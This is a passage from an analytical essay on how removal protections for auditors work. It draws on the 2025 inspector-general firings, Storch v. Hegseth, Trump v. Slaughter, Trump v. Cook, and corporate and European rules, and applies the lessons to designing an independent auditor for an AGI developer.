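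The complaint describes much the same treatment of the other seven. Within days they had lost access to their email, files and offices, and their agencies moved to stop their pay. The heads of the audited departments and their staff did all of this, so the White House did not have to. The Inspector General Act forbids agency heads from blocking an audit, but their staff still run the network and issue the building badges.

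A lockout at an AGI developer could be even quicker. Almost everything its auditor needed, such as training records and test results, would be on the developer's computers, and an administrator could close the auditor's account in a minute. Requiring approval from somebody outside management to close the account would help. The auditor could also keep copies of working papers with a cleared outside body. Those copies would create a security risk, so they should not include the models.

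### How many inspectors general did Trump dismiss?

Published counts differ mainly because of one vacant post and one later dismissal.

| Count | Whom it includes |
|---|---|
| 17 | The inspectors general in office whom Trump dismissed on 24 January |
| 18 | Those 17 and the Treasury Department's post, which was already vacant |
| 19 | Those 18 and the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whom Trump dismissed on 11 February |
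| 21 | The original 17 and four later dismissals, including the one at USAID, but not the Treasury |

Cornett (2025) explains the first three figures in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*. The Congressional Research Service also gives 18, but for removals "early" in the term, so the eighteenth inspector general it counts could be either the Treasury's or USAID's. The fourth figure is Pasternak's.

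At the Treasury, the White House sent its dismissal email to Loren Sciurba, a career deputy who was running the office but had never been inspector general, even on an acting basis. The office pointed this out and asked what the White House meant, but received no answer, and Sciurba carried on as deputy. Since the White House did not know whether the post was occupied, it had probably not examined how well any occupant was doing the job.

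### Dismissals that followed a warning

On 10 February 2025, the office of USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, warned that the administration's dismantling of the agency had made it nearly impossible to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian funds. Knickmeyer (2025) reported that Trump fired Martin the next day. Like the earlier dismissals, his took effect immediately, according to an email he sent to colleagues, quoted in CBS News' *Trump fires USAID inspector general who released report*.

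Pasternak describes three more cases. René Rocque became the Education Department's acting inspector general after Trump dismissed her boss in January. On 23 May she wrote to House committees that the department had spent six weeks denying or delaying her office's access to documents and staff. Trump replaced her on 4 June. A president may replace an acting inspector general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, which in this case meant by 5 May. So either the White House had decided to replace Rocque before she wrote, or it broke the notice rule again.

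In October, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi of the Export-Import Bank without giving proper notice or any reason. In early November, he dismissed Joe Allen of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. According to press reports, Allen was about to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office.

Three of the four later dismissals came just before or just after a warning to Congress or the public. That timing is hard to attribute to chance, but it does not prove a motive, and Public Citizen campaigns against these removals. According to Cornett, a staff member in another audit office told a Senate committee that "everyone down to our entry level auditors" had noticed what happened at USAID.

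### What the eight inspectors general asked for

Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in January sued on 12 February, in Storch v. Hegseth. Robert Storch had been the Pentagon's inspector general, and Pete Hegseth was the secretary of defense. Seven of the eight had worked in cabinet departments, including Defense, State and Veterans Affairs, and the other was Ware of the Small Business Administration. Together they had overseen more than $5 trillion a year in spending. One was Christi Grimm, whose report on hospital shortages Trump had attacked in 2020.

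The eight did not dispute that the president could remove them, but argued that he had to follow the procedure in the Act. Until he did, they said, they were still in office and the emails had no legal effect. They claimed that the agency heads had broken the Act by locking them out, and that the agency heads and the president had acted beyond their legal powers. In case both claims failed, they also asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order compelling officials to perform a clear legal duty.

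The inspectors general who sued asked the court to declare that they still lawfully held office, forbid the agency heads from obstructing them, and award them back pay. The order against the agency heads mattered most, because a declaration alone would not have reactivated their badges.

The eight inspectors general argued that they should be reinstated, even for a month, because the notice was meant to let Congress object before a removal took effect. They also said that the dismissals had damaged their reputations and frightened the staff of every audit office.

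In the complaint, seven of the eight plaintiffs said they had a legal right to return to senior career posts in government, provided they had not left because of misconduct, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This could be a valuable protection, because an auditor with that right would lose less if dismissed. The auditor of a sole AGI developer would have such a post to return to only if somebody created one in advance.

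### The government's defense

The administration's lawyers first argued that the wording of the statute did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an inspector general, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. This argument is weak because the Act says that the president must write to Congress "not later than 30 days before the removal", and weaker still because the president had not notified Congress at all.

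The constitutional argument was much more serious. Article II gives the executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove the officials who exercise it for him. A rule that makes him wait a month and justify himself to Congress before removing an official limits that power. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, called at-will removal the "overwhelming default rule" and argued that the few exceptions did not apply. His support for the government is striking because he was a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, one of the departments whose inspector general Trump had just dismissed.

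A notice rule can be defended on the ground that it only delays a removal and leaves the decision entirely to the president. Whether that defense succeeds depends on how far the Supreme Court will go in rejecting limits on removal. According to Cornett, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought the government could argue that the notice requirements were unconstitutional because the Court had been eroding a 1988 decision that allowed some of those limits.

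### The ruling of 24 September 2025

The eight inspectors general asked for emergency relief two days after filing suit and three weeks after the emails dismissing them. Judge Ana Reyes turned them down the same day in a ten-minute hearing. She threatened them with sanctions if they did not withdraw the request, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites the *New York Times*.

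In March she asked them to explain what irreparable harm they were suffering, given that they might return for only 30 days and spend those on leave. At a full hearing on 27 March she said she was not comfortable letting Trump break the law without consequence. She then took almost six months to decide. Meanwhile, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight, and the plaintiffs wrote to the court three times about new developments.

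Reyes ruled on 24 September, eight months to the day after the emails. It was "obvious", she wrote, that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to put anyone back in office. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) and Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quote enough of the opinion to follow her reasoning:

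1. A court will issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, only to prevent irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that money could not repair later.
2. Nobody disputes that the president may remove inspectors general.
3. If the court reinstated the eight, he could send Congress the notice and the reasons, and lawfully dismiss them 30 days later.
4. The most they had lost was therefore 30 days in office, which "is not irreparable harm" (the words also appear in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

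The judge did not have to decide whether the Act was constitutional, because the eight inspectors general would have lost this argument either way. She wrote that the missing notice violated a statute but was "not a structural breach" of the kind that would justify an injunction. She also wrote that the eight had deserved better from their government.

The third step is the most questionable. It assumes that Trump would have written a detailed explanation for each of the eight, and that nothing Congress did in the following month would have changed his mind. Congress had created the notice period because it thought its response might sometimes change a president's mind. But Reyes had to consider what the eight had lost, and it was Congress that lost the chance to object. A different judge might have given more weight to the damage to their reputations, but it is harder to see how any judge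 could have given them more than the 30 days in the statute.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

Reyes did not decide whether the eight should receive back pay. The Supreme Court was about to consider *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's attempt to fire a Federal Trade Commission member whom a statute protected from removal. Reyes wrote that limits on the president's removal power were already "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", so she paused the inspectors general's case until the Court had ruled.

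That took until the following summer. The two sides filed a joint status report on 13 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. On 20 July, Reyes told them to arrange a conference for the week of 24 August and to say by 3 August what they would argue in their motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. A year and a half after the emails, the eight had still won no back pay. The Supreme Court's decision may not settle the matter, since the Congressional Research Service wrote in August that the decision's effect on inspectors general was unclear.

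The Senate confirmed a new inspector general for Veterans Affairs before Reyes ruled. By early 2026, at least four of the eight posts had new holders, judging by the appointments Pasternak lists. Reinstatement becomes more disruptive the longer a successor serves. The Office of Rep. Huffman's *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), an August article on the Democratic congressman's website, described one of the new inspectors general, a former Republican congressman, as lavishing praise on Trump.

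Another case has since tested the same constitutional defense. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, by email, citing Article II. The law allows the department to dismiss such prosecutors only for cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service" and after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). On 26 October 2026 Judge Furman rejected the department's argument that Article II overrode those limits. He said that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*).

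This helps the eight somewhat, because it shows that at least one judge thinks Congress can still attach conditions to a dismissal, even after *Slaughter*. But the attorney general appoints prosecutors like Comey, while the president appoints the inspectors general of large agencies, and courts have usually given the most protection to his power over his own appointees.

### A protection is only as good as its remedy

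When a dismissal violates an auditor's protections against removal, the remedy depends on who can sue, how quickly a court will act, what it can order, and who controls the building in the meantime. Someone designing an audit office could easily overlook these questions while working on the grounds for dismissal.

The dismissed officials could sue, but Congress was entitled to the notice of the dismissals. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Democratic senators wanted the eight inspectors general reinstated, but they were in the minority and could only file a brief.

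The last of the four probably matters most, because it determines who suffers from delay. The agency heads controlled the offices from the first working day, so they had what they wanted for as long as the case lasted. If the law had kept the inspectors general in office until a judge approved the dismissal, the government would have been the side pressing for a quick hearing.

An AGI developer's charter could reverse the burden by letting the auditor keep full access until an outside arbitrator ruled, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks. Eight months would be far too long, since a developer might train and deploy several new models in that time. The charter would need an exception for an auditor whom management credibly accused of stealing secrets. That auditor's deputy, rather than someone management chose, should take over the access at once.

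### Does a notice rule without reinstatement deter anyone?

It is tempting to conclude from *Storch v. Hegseth* that a right to notice is worthless if courts will not enforce it by reinstatement. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A president obeys a rule he dislikes only if breaking it would cost him more than obeying it.
2. Obeying the notice rule costs him a month's delay and an explanation that may embarrass him.
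3. If courts will not reinstate anyone, breaking the rule costs him almost nothing in court.
4. Nobody else will make him pay for breaking it.
5. So the rule does not deter him.

The first premise is too strong. No court reinstated Gerald Walpin after Obama removed him in 2009, yet Trump still notified Congress of both his dismissals in 2020, and Biden did the same in 2024. Presidents may obey such a rule out of habit, on legal advice or because they need the Senate's goodwill. By 2025 these reasons were apparently no longer enough, at least for Trump.

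The second premise is true, though a short letter is little trouble for a president who does not mind a public dispute. The delay would have been a bigger problem for him. If Trump had given proper notice on 24 January, the dismissals could not have taken effect until 23 February. The inspectors general would have been at work during some of the new administration's most disruptive weeks, unless he had found that they posed a threat.

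The third premise holds up well. The eight inspectors general may yet receive back pay, but taxpayers would cover it. If each had earned $200,000 a year, the total would be about $130,000 for 30 days or $2.4 million for 18 months. The best evidence for the premise is that Trump again dismissed an inspector general without notice in October, at the Export-Import Bank, after Reyes had ruled in September that such dismissals were illegal.

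The fourth premise was true mainly because Congress chose not to act, though some members protested. Grassley, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, wrote to Trump on 28 January to demand the missing notice and reasons. Two weeks later Trump had not publicly replied. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that Storch's removal was illegal and that Congress had received neither notice nor reasons. She asked him not to interfere with investigations by the inspector general's office.

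In 2020 Grassley obtained written reasons within eight days by blocking two nominees. In 2025 the Senate instead confirmed new inspectors general, including one for a post that a plaintiff said he still lawfully held. The Senate had a respectable reason, since the alternative was to leave audit offices under acting heads for years. But the confirmations also showed the White House that it could break the notice rule and still get its nominees confirmed. According to Cornett, an employee of one audit office told the Senate committee that the firings and "the lack of congressional response" had shown that the Act "doesn't protect us at all".

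A rule that requires notice of a dismissal but does not provide for reinstatement will not deter a president who is willing to break the law openly and whose legislature will not punish him. It may still deter a more cautious president, or one who faces a hostile Senate.

With the same Congress, adding reinstatement would probably have put the eight back in office for only a month before the president dismissed them again by letter. Reyes refused to reinstate them because the president could lawfully dismiss them again for almost any reason he gave in writing. If the Act had allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and the courts had upheld that limit, the president could not have counted on a second dismissal, and the eight would have lost much more than 30 days in office.

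## Removal only for cause, or only by a large majority

A for-cause rule goes further than a notice rule because it allows dismissal only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and writing an embarrassing report is not one of them.

How much a restriction on removal protects an auditor depends on which grounds count, who decides whether the auditor's conduct meets them, and how many people have to agree. A rule that is strict in one of these respects can be useless in another. For example, even a short list of grounds does little to stop a chief executive from removing the head of audit if he alone decides whether she has neglected her duties.

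US statutes usually allow removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". These grounds are broader than they sound. As Garvey notes, the Supreme Court once suggested that they could cover "any number of actual or perceived transgressions", and an appeals court thought they ruled out little more than dismissal for personal or partisan reasons, or for no reason. "Inefficiency" is the dangerous ground for an auditor, because good audits are slow and expensive and often find nothing wrong. The House still included it in a bill it passed in 2020 to protect inspectors general.

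### Who has to agree

Some American audit offices already have a for-cause rule, a large-majority rule or both.

| Inspector general | Grounds for removal | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal Service | Cause only | 7 of 9 governors | 3 |
| Capitol Police | Any | All 3 voting board members | 1 |
| Agency run by a five-member board | Any, with notice and reasons to Congress | Two-thirds, so 4 of 5 | 2 |
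| Large agency | Any, with notice and reasons to Congress | The president's alone | None |

The three voting members of the Capitol Police Board are the sergeants at arms of the House and the Senate and the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings. They can remove the inspector general for any reason, but only if all three agree. The House and the Senate each choose their own sergeant at arms, so no one person chooses all three members. This matters more than the size of the majority, because if one founder has chosen all nine directors of a company, even a unanimous vote may reflect only the founder's opinion.

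A two-thirds requirement adds nothing on a three-member board, where two votes are already a majority. A fraction is also easy to manipulate by emptying seats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats, and no more than three may go to one party. With every seat full, a two-thirds vote to remove its inspector general took four votes, including at least one from outside the president's party. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats. If the fraction applies to the members still serving, the remaining Republicans could now dismiss the inspector general by themselves.

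The Postal Service's rule requires seven governors to agree before the inspector general can be removed. Because that number is fixed, firing some of the governors makes removal harder. But if fewer than seven are in office, nobody can remove the inspector general. The Postal Service had no governors from December 2016 to August 2018, so nobody could have removed its inspector general during that time, even for misconduct. An AGI developer could also require a fixed number of votes, but let an outside arbitrator decide on removal when too few seats are filled.

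### Why the FTC's protection fell

One of the two commissioners Trump fired, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. The law allowed her removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Trump had alleged none of these, writing instead that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the for-cause rule was unconstitutional.

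The majority reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone.
2. The president cannot exercise it alone, so he needs officers to help him.
3. Those officers use his power, and voters hold him responsible for what they do.
4. He can only be responsible for them if he can remove the ones he does not trust.
5. So Congress may not limit his reasons for removing them.

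The Court held that the FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld the same removal protection for FTC commissioners. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as now "on precarious legal footing".

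The fourth step is the weakest when applied to auditors, because an obedient auditor is of very little use, while an obedient trade commissioner may still do useful work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accepted that officials should be accountable to the president but thought the Constitution also made room for impartiality. She quoted Senator Daniel Webster, who warned in 1835 that an unlimited power to dismiss would breed "pliant subserviancy".

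### Why the Federal Reserve's protection survived

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order that kept Lisa Cook in office while the case over her attempted dismissal continued. Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of another agency accused Cook online of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Five days later, Trump announced that he was firing her.

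The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered only to private shareholders. A second bank followed in 1816, and the president could appoint and remove just five of its 25 directors. The founders believed that even a suspicion of political interference could ruin a bank's credit. The Court held that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of these two banks.

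Sotomayor agreed about the Federal Reserve but asked why only monetary policy should qualify. The question is fair because suspicion of political interference undermines an audit at least as much as it undermines a currency. But the Court relied on the tradition as well as the reason for it, and inspectors general have no comparable tradition. The closest thing to an auditor in the first federal government was the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked the public accounts. The dissent cited Thomas Jefferson, who wrote as president that he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's work. The majority replied that James Madison's 1789 proposal to give the Comptroller a fixed term expressly let the president end it early.

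*Cook* is useful to anyone drafting a for-cause rule, even outside central banking. The government argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause, but the Court held that judges may review his decision. It also refused to let minor lapses count as cause. Both the seriousness of the misconduct and its connection to the job matter. The main question is whether the accusation shows that the official is unfit or is just a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. That would be a good test to write into an auditor's contract.

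The Court also held that an official with a fixed term who can be removed only "for cause" has an old common-law right to notice and a chance to respond. Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for doing so, but not to anything like a full trial. She could keep working while the case went on, unlike the eight inspectors general in *Storch v. Hegseth*.

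The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause partly because of the Federal Reserve's special status, so another office might get a lower one. The ruling was also provisional. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that Trump may try again with a proper procedure, and that nobody has yet decided whether mortgage fraud would be sufficient cause.

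Cook's case also shows that for-cause rules give anyone who wants to remove a protected official a reason to look for misconduct. The alleged mortgage fraud dated from before she joined the Federal Reserve. The auditor of a sole AGI developer should expect people to search her past too. A rule that counted only job-related conduct as cause would discourage this, though it would need an exception for serious crimes.

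### What Slaughter left open

The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, from inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. The Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether this is still the law. According to Sotomayor, the government did not deny at the hearing that its reasoning would also apply to inferior officers and perhaps ordinary civil servants.

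Judge Michael Nachmanoff was the first to consider the question after *Slaughter*. The Trump administration had fired Mary Comans, chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, who supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion. The administration argued that *Perkins* covered only minor officials with no say in policy. Nachmanoff held that Congress could still protect her from removal. In *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) think he was right, because a superior whom the president can fire could always overrule her. They also think the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court soon.

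Judge Furman's October ruling for the prosecutor Maurene Comey supports the same conclusion. But both are trial judges, and the higher courts have not settled the matter. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported in August that in the autumn an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration judges.

### Do inspectors general use the president's power?

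An inspector general investigates the government but does not regulate the public, so it is unclear whether Congress can bar the president from removing one without cause.

The argument for applying *Slaughter* to inspectors general starts with their powers. They can issue subpoenas that courts will enforce, and their staff can make arrests and carry out search warrants under the attorney general's supervision. The majority in *Slaughter* described both investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive". The inspectors general of large agencies are also presidential appointees working in the president's own departments. *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief* (2025), which the conservative legal group America First Legal filed before *Slaughter*, argues that they are principal officers with broad executive powers.

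On the other side, inspectors general cannot make anyone in their agency do anything. They may recommend a change, but they can neither order nor forbid it, and the law bars them from running programs. They do not write rules for the public or decide cases against companies. *Slaughter* itself distinguishes the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its job. That sounds a lot like an inspector general. (Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion, but it still had five votes.)

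However, the same opinion allows Congress to create independent bodies to help it but not to "foist those agencies upon the President". An inspector general's office inside the Defense Department seems to be one that Congress has imposed on the President. The reasoning better supports auditors who belong to the legislature, such as the head of GAO.

A second argument against applying *Slaughter* is that inspectors general are inferior officers, because the agency head supervises them. Soon after the January dismissals, Lawfare (2025) said that inspectors general probably were inferior officers, but also that the administration had a "pretty strong argument" against even the notice rule.

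Under this argument, the more closely the agency head supervises the inspector general, the stronger the legal case for protecting the inspector general from removal, even though close supervision is bad for audits. Courts have sometimes called the supervision "nominal", which weakens the argument. *Perkins* also concerned officers appointed by department heads. The inspectors general of smaller agencies are appointed this way, but the president appoints the others. Congress could let cabinet secretaries appoint those too, but then each secretary would choose the person who audits the department.

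In 2021 Garvey concluded that Congress could probably give most inspectors general for-cause protection. He doubted that it could do so at agencies whose board members had the same protection, because the Supreme Court had rejected two layers of it in 2010. After *Slaughter*, a for-cause rule for inspectors general whom the president appoints would probably fail. A rule for those at the smaller agencies with boards is more likely to survive than before, because if the president can fire the board at will, only one layer of protection is left.

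That one layer might not be enough. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* raises the question of whether the president could dismiss an inferior officer without going through the official who appointed her.

Congress could make removal protection for the auditor of a government AGI project more likely to survive in court by withholding the powers that look most executive. Losing the power to make arrests would hardly affect the auditor's work, and losing subpoenas would not affect its work inside the government, because inspectors general may not subpoena federal agencies and rely on a separate right of access. But if the project hired a private company to build the system, as MacAskill's draft treaty envisages, a subpoena might be the only way to get the company's records.

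### What a company can promise

These constitutional limits on Congress do not apply to a private company's promises to its own auditor, but company law limits those promises too. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A promise never to fire the head of audit without cause takes a small part of that management away from future boards.

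A lawsuit against Moelis & Company, an investment bank, tested how much of its power a board can give up by contract. Before going public in 2014, the bank agreed to get its founder's consent for 18 kinds of decision. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, held that most of these consent rights violated section 141(a) because the company had put them in a private contract instead of its charter. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his judgment in January 2026 because the fund had sued too late.

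By then the state legislature had changed the law. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take a particular action, or will take it only with someone's consent. The company must get something in return, and the promise cannot include anything that would be illegal in a charter. A promise about one employee restricts a board much less than 18 consent rights do, so it might have survived even under Laster's reading, but section 122(18) removes most of the doubt.

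So a Delaware company can probably bind itself. Whether anyone could hold it to the promise depends on the form the promise takes.

An employment contract is the simplest and weakest form of protection against removal. American courts very rarely order an employer to keep somebody on, so a dismissed auditor would normally get money but not regain access. A sole AGI developer could pay almost any sum a court was likely to award.

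The company could instead write into its charter that dismissing the head of audit requires the votes of, say, seven of its nine directors. Delaware law allows this, and repealing the rule takes the same large majority. This works well in a company with many small shareholders, but badly if a founder controls the votes and can replace the directors.

To stop her, the company would need to make its promise to someone she cannot replace. It could sell one share to an outside trust and agree with the trust not to dismiss the head of audit unless an arbitrator finds cause. If the company broke the agreement, the trust could ask a Delaware court to block the dismissal. The trust would be enforcing its own contract, so the judge would not have to order an employer to keep an unwanted employee at the employee's request.

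The trust is now the weak point. It could agree to cancel the contract, so the founder would try to influence the choice of trustees. It would also need money for lawyers and advance notice of any dismissal. Section 122(18) leaves directors' ordinary duties to the company in place, so a board could argue that keeping this particular auditor would breach them. Nobody else could easily enforce the agreement, including the public, which has the most to lose from a badly audited AGI developer but is not a party to the agreement.

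### European rules for control staff

Since 2013, the EU's Capital Requirements Directive has forbidden banks to remove their head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. In 2024 the EU extended this rule to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The rule does not limit the grounds for removal, so those directors can approve the dismissal of an auditor they find difficult. The rule would have helped David Julian of Wells Fargo only if the audit committee had been willing to keep him.

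The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, instead limits the reasons for dismissal. It requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. Article 38(3) says that the employer may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job, but it does not require anyone else to approve a dismissal.

A law that requires cause for removal protects an officer more than one that only bans retaliation, because the employer has to show a good reason for the removal. Under a ban on retaliation alone, an officer who suspects it may have to show the employer's actual motive.

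A German case shows the difference. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer a few months after the appointment, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal and data protection work. The dismissal was not obviously retaliation, so article 38(3) alone might not have protected the officer. But German law also requires "just cause" to dismiss such an officer, and the German courts did not think the restructuring qualified. They asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a country could be stricter than the GDPR. In *Leistritz* (2022), the court said a country could, provided the employer could still dismiss an officer who was no longer qualified or was not doing the job properly.

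An invalid dismissal in Germany generally leaves the employment in force, so the officer can keep the job instead of having to accept money. Combining the German rule on grounds with the banking rule on approval would give an internal auditor roughly the same protection as the Postal Service's inspector general. There seems to be no technical obstacle to requiring this of an AGI developer, but a legislature would have to be willing to do it.

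### Do for-cause rules protect bad auditors?

For-cause rules do protect some weak auditors, because one who is mediocre, out of date or hard to work with may never do anything that an arbitrator would call neglect. This would be worse than usual at a sole AGI developer, where no competitor would catch what a weak audit missed. Inspectors general disagreed about a for-cause rule when Congress considered one in 2008. A panel that GAO convened in 2006 heard that such a rule could isolate an inspector general from the agency head, whose cooperation the office needs.

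Whether a for-cause rule is worth having depends on how often management tries to dismiss good auditors. Suppose that 10 of every 100 heads of audit are bad and that management tries to dismiss half of those. It also tries to dismiss one in five of the 90 good ones, after reports it dislikes. That makes 5 justified attempts and 18 unjustified ones. If the rule blocks 80% of the unjustified attempts and 40% of the justified ones, it keeps about 14 good auditors and 2 bad ones in their jobs. If management tried to dismiss only one good auditor in 50, the rule would keep one or two good auditors and still keep 2 bad ones, so it would hardly be worth having.

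These numbers are invented, and they leave out good auditors who soften their reports to avoid trouble. Counting those auditors would strengthen the case for the rule. The first set of figures seems closer to the truth for a sole AGI developer, where an honest report might delay the most valuable product in the world.

An objection that is harder to answer is that legal protection may not much change how people behave. The law professor Zachary Price, in *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* (Notice & Comment), cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between agencies' legal protections and their reputations for independence. Until recently, most attorneys general tried to keep politics out of prosecutions although they have never had any protection, while the FTC's members became steadily more partisan even though they were protected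 for decades.

Price thinks protection from removal probably matters more for career officials than for commissioners. A fired commissioner can expect to find another good job and may even be proud of being fired, while a career official needs the salary. The auditor of a sole AGI developer would be in the career official's position, or a worse one.

The procedure in *Cook* also makes it easier to remove an auditor who really is bad. Explaining the evidence, hearing a reply and meeting a deadline could take a few weeks, far less time than an Integrity Committee investigation. The *Leistritz* judgment suggests that the grounds for removal should expressly include losing the necessary expertise, which someone auditing an AI developer could lose quite quickly.

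Some failings will still be obvious to everyone who works with the auditor but impossible to prove. For these, requiring a large majority works better than a list of grounds for removal, because directors can vote on their judgment without having to prove the failing. If seven of nine directors, chosen by several different bodies, think the head of audit is bad at the job, they are probably right.

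## Long fixed terms and auditors who work for the legislature

A for-cause removal rule does not protect an auditor from being denied another term. If she wants to be reappointed, whoever decides on renewal can punish a harsh report by appointing someone else, without proving neglect or giving any reason. The usual remedy is a long, non-renewable term. The auditor then has no reappointment to hope for, and she has less to lose from dismissal as her term nears its end.

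The term should also be long compared with the careers of the people audited. A US president can normally serve eight years at most, so if the chief auditor's term is 15 years, even a two-term president has only about a 50% chance of filling the post.

Fifteen years would be too long a term at an AGI developer. An auditor appointed in 2011 would have started before the current boom in machine learning, and might now understand little of what the developer was building. A single term of five to seven years seems more sensible. But a shorter term gives auditors more reason to think about their next job, so it becomes more important to offer a pension that they lose if they join the developer.

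The United States and the United Kingdom protect their national auditors by appointing them for a single long term and having them work for the legislature. Most of the people they audit work for the executive.

### The American and British auditors

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the president appoints the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, to a single 15-year term with the Senate's consent. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders recommends at least three people to the president.

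Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, though it can do so by impeachment or, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, by joint resolution. It can use a joint resolution only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or "conduct involving moral turpitude". The resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A president and a bare majority in both houses could therefore remove a Comptroller General over an audit they disliked, with "inefficiency" as a fairly easy pretext, but neither could do it alone.

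The Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons, heads Britain's National Audit Office. Sir John Bourn held the post for 20 years, with no fixed term, and left in 2008 after criticism of his travel and hospitality expenses. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 limited the post to a single ten-year term and gave the National Audit Office a board with a majority of outsiders.

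| | US Comptroller General | UK Comptroller and Auditor General |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 15 years, once | 10 years, once |
| Who proposes candidates | A commission of ten congressional leaders | The prime minister, with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee |
| Who appoints | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Crown, after a vote of the Commons |
| Who can remove | Congress, by impeachment, or by joint resolution for listed causes | The Crown, on an address (a formal request) from both Houses of Parliament |
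| Who decides the office's budget | Congress | The Commons, on a proposal from the Public Accounts Commission |

The British rule doesn't specify grounds for removing the auditor. A government with a majority in the Commons could probably pass an address for removal there, so the auditor's protection comes from the House of Lords, which no government fully controls, and from the public controversy an attempt would cause.

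The British appointment rule is stronger than the American one. The prime minister cannot propose an auditor without the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and by convention the chair comes from the opposition. The American commission gives the minority party no such veto, and a party that controls both houses has six of the ten seats.

The British budget rule is also good because it prevents the Treasury, one of the main bodies the audit office examines, from cutting the office's funding on its own. The Public Accounts Commission must consider the Treasury's advice on the office's budget but may reject that advice. The commission consists of the committee's chair, the leader of the House and seven other MPs who are not ministers.

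### What Congress cannot give its own auditor

In 1985 Congress passed a law to force the federal deficit down. If the deficit was going to exceed a yearly target, the Comptroller General would work out how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Congress presumably chose the Comptroller General because both parties trusted the office.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck the arrangement down the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*, by seven votes to two. Its reasoning was short:

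1. Deciding what a law requires and making the president carry it out is executing the law.
2. Congress may play no direct part in executing the laws.
3. An official whom Congress can remove, other than by impeachment, answers to Congress.
4. So that official may not execute the laws.

The third step is doubtful as a description of how Comptrollers General behave. Justice Blackmun, dissenting in *Bowsher v. Synar*, agreed with a colleague that it was "unrealistic" to think the removal rule made the Comptroller General subservient to Congress. The rule gives Congress little leverage, because removal requires a listed cause, a hearing and usually the president's signature. But the majority was concerned with whom the official would have to fear, which is also the right question to ask about an auditor.

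Under *Bowsher*, an auditor who belongs to Congress may only investigate, report and recommend, but the president cannot dismiss that auditor. Congress could instead place the auditor inside the executive, where the auditor may hold executive powers, but since *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss such an auditor at will.

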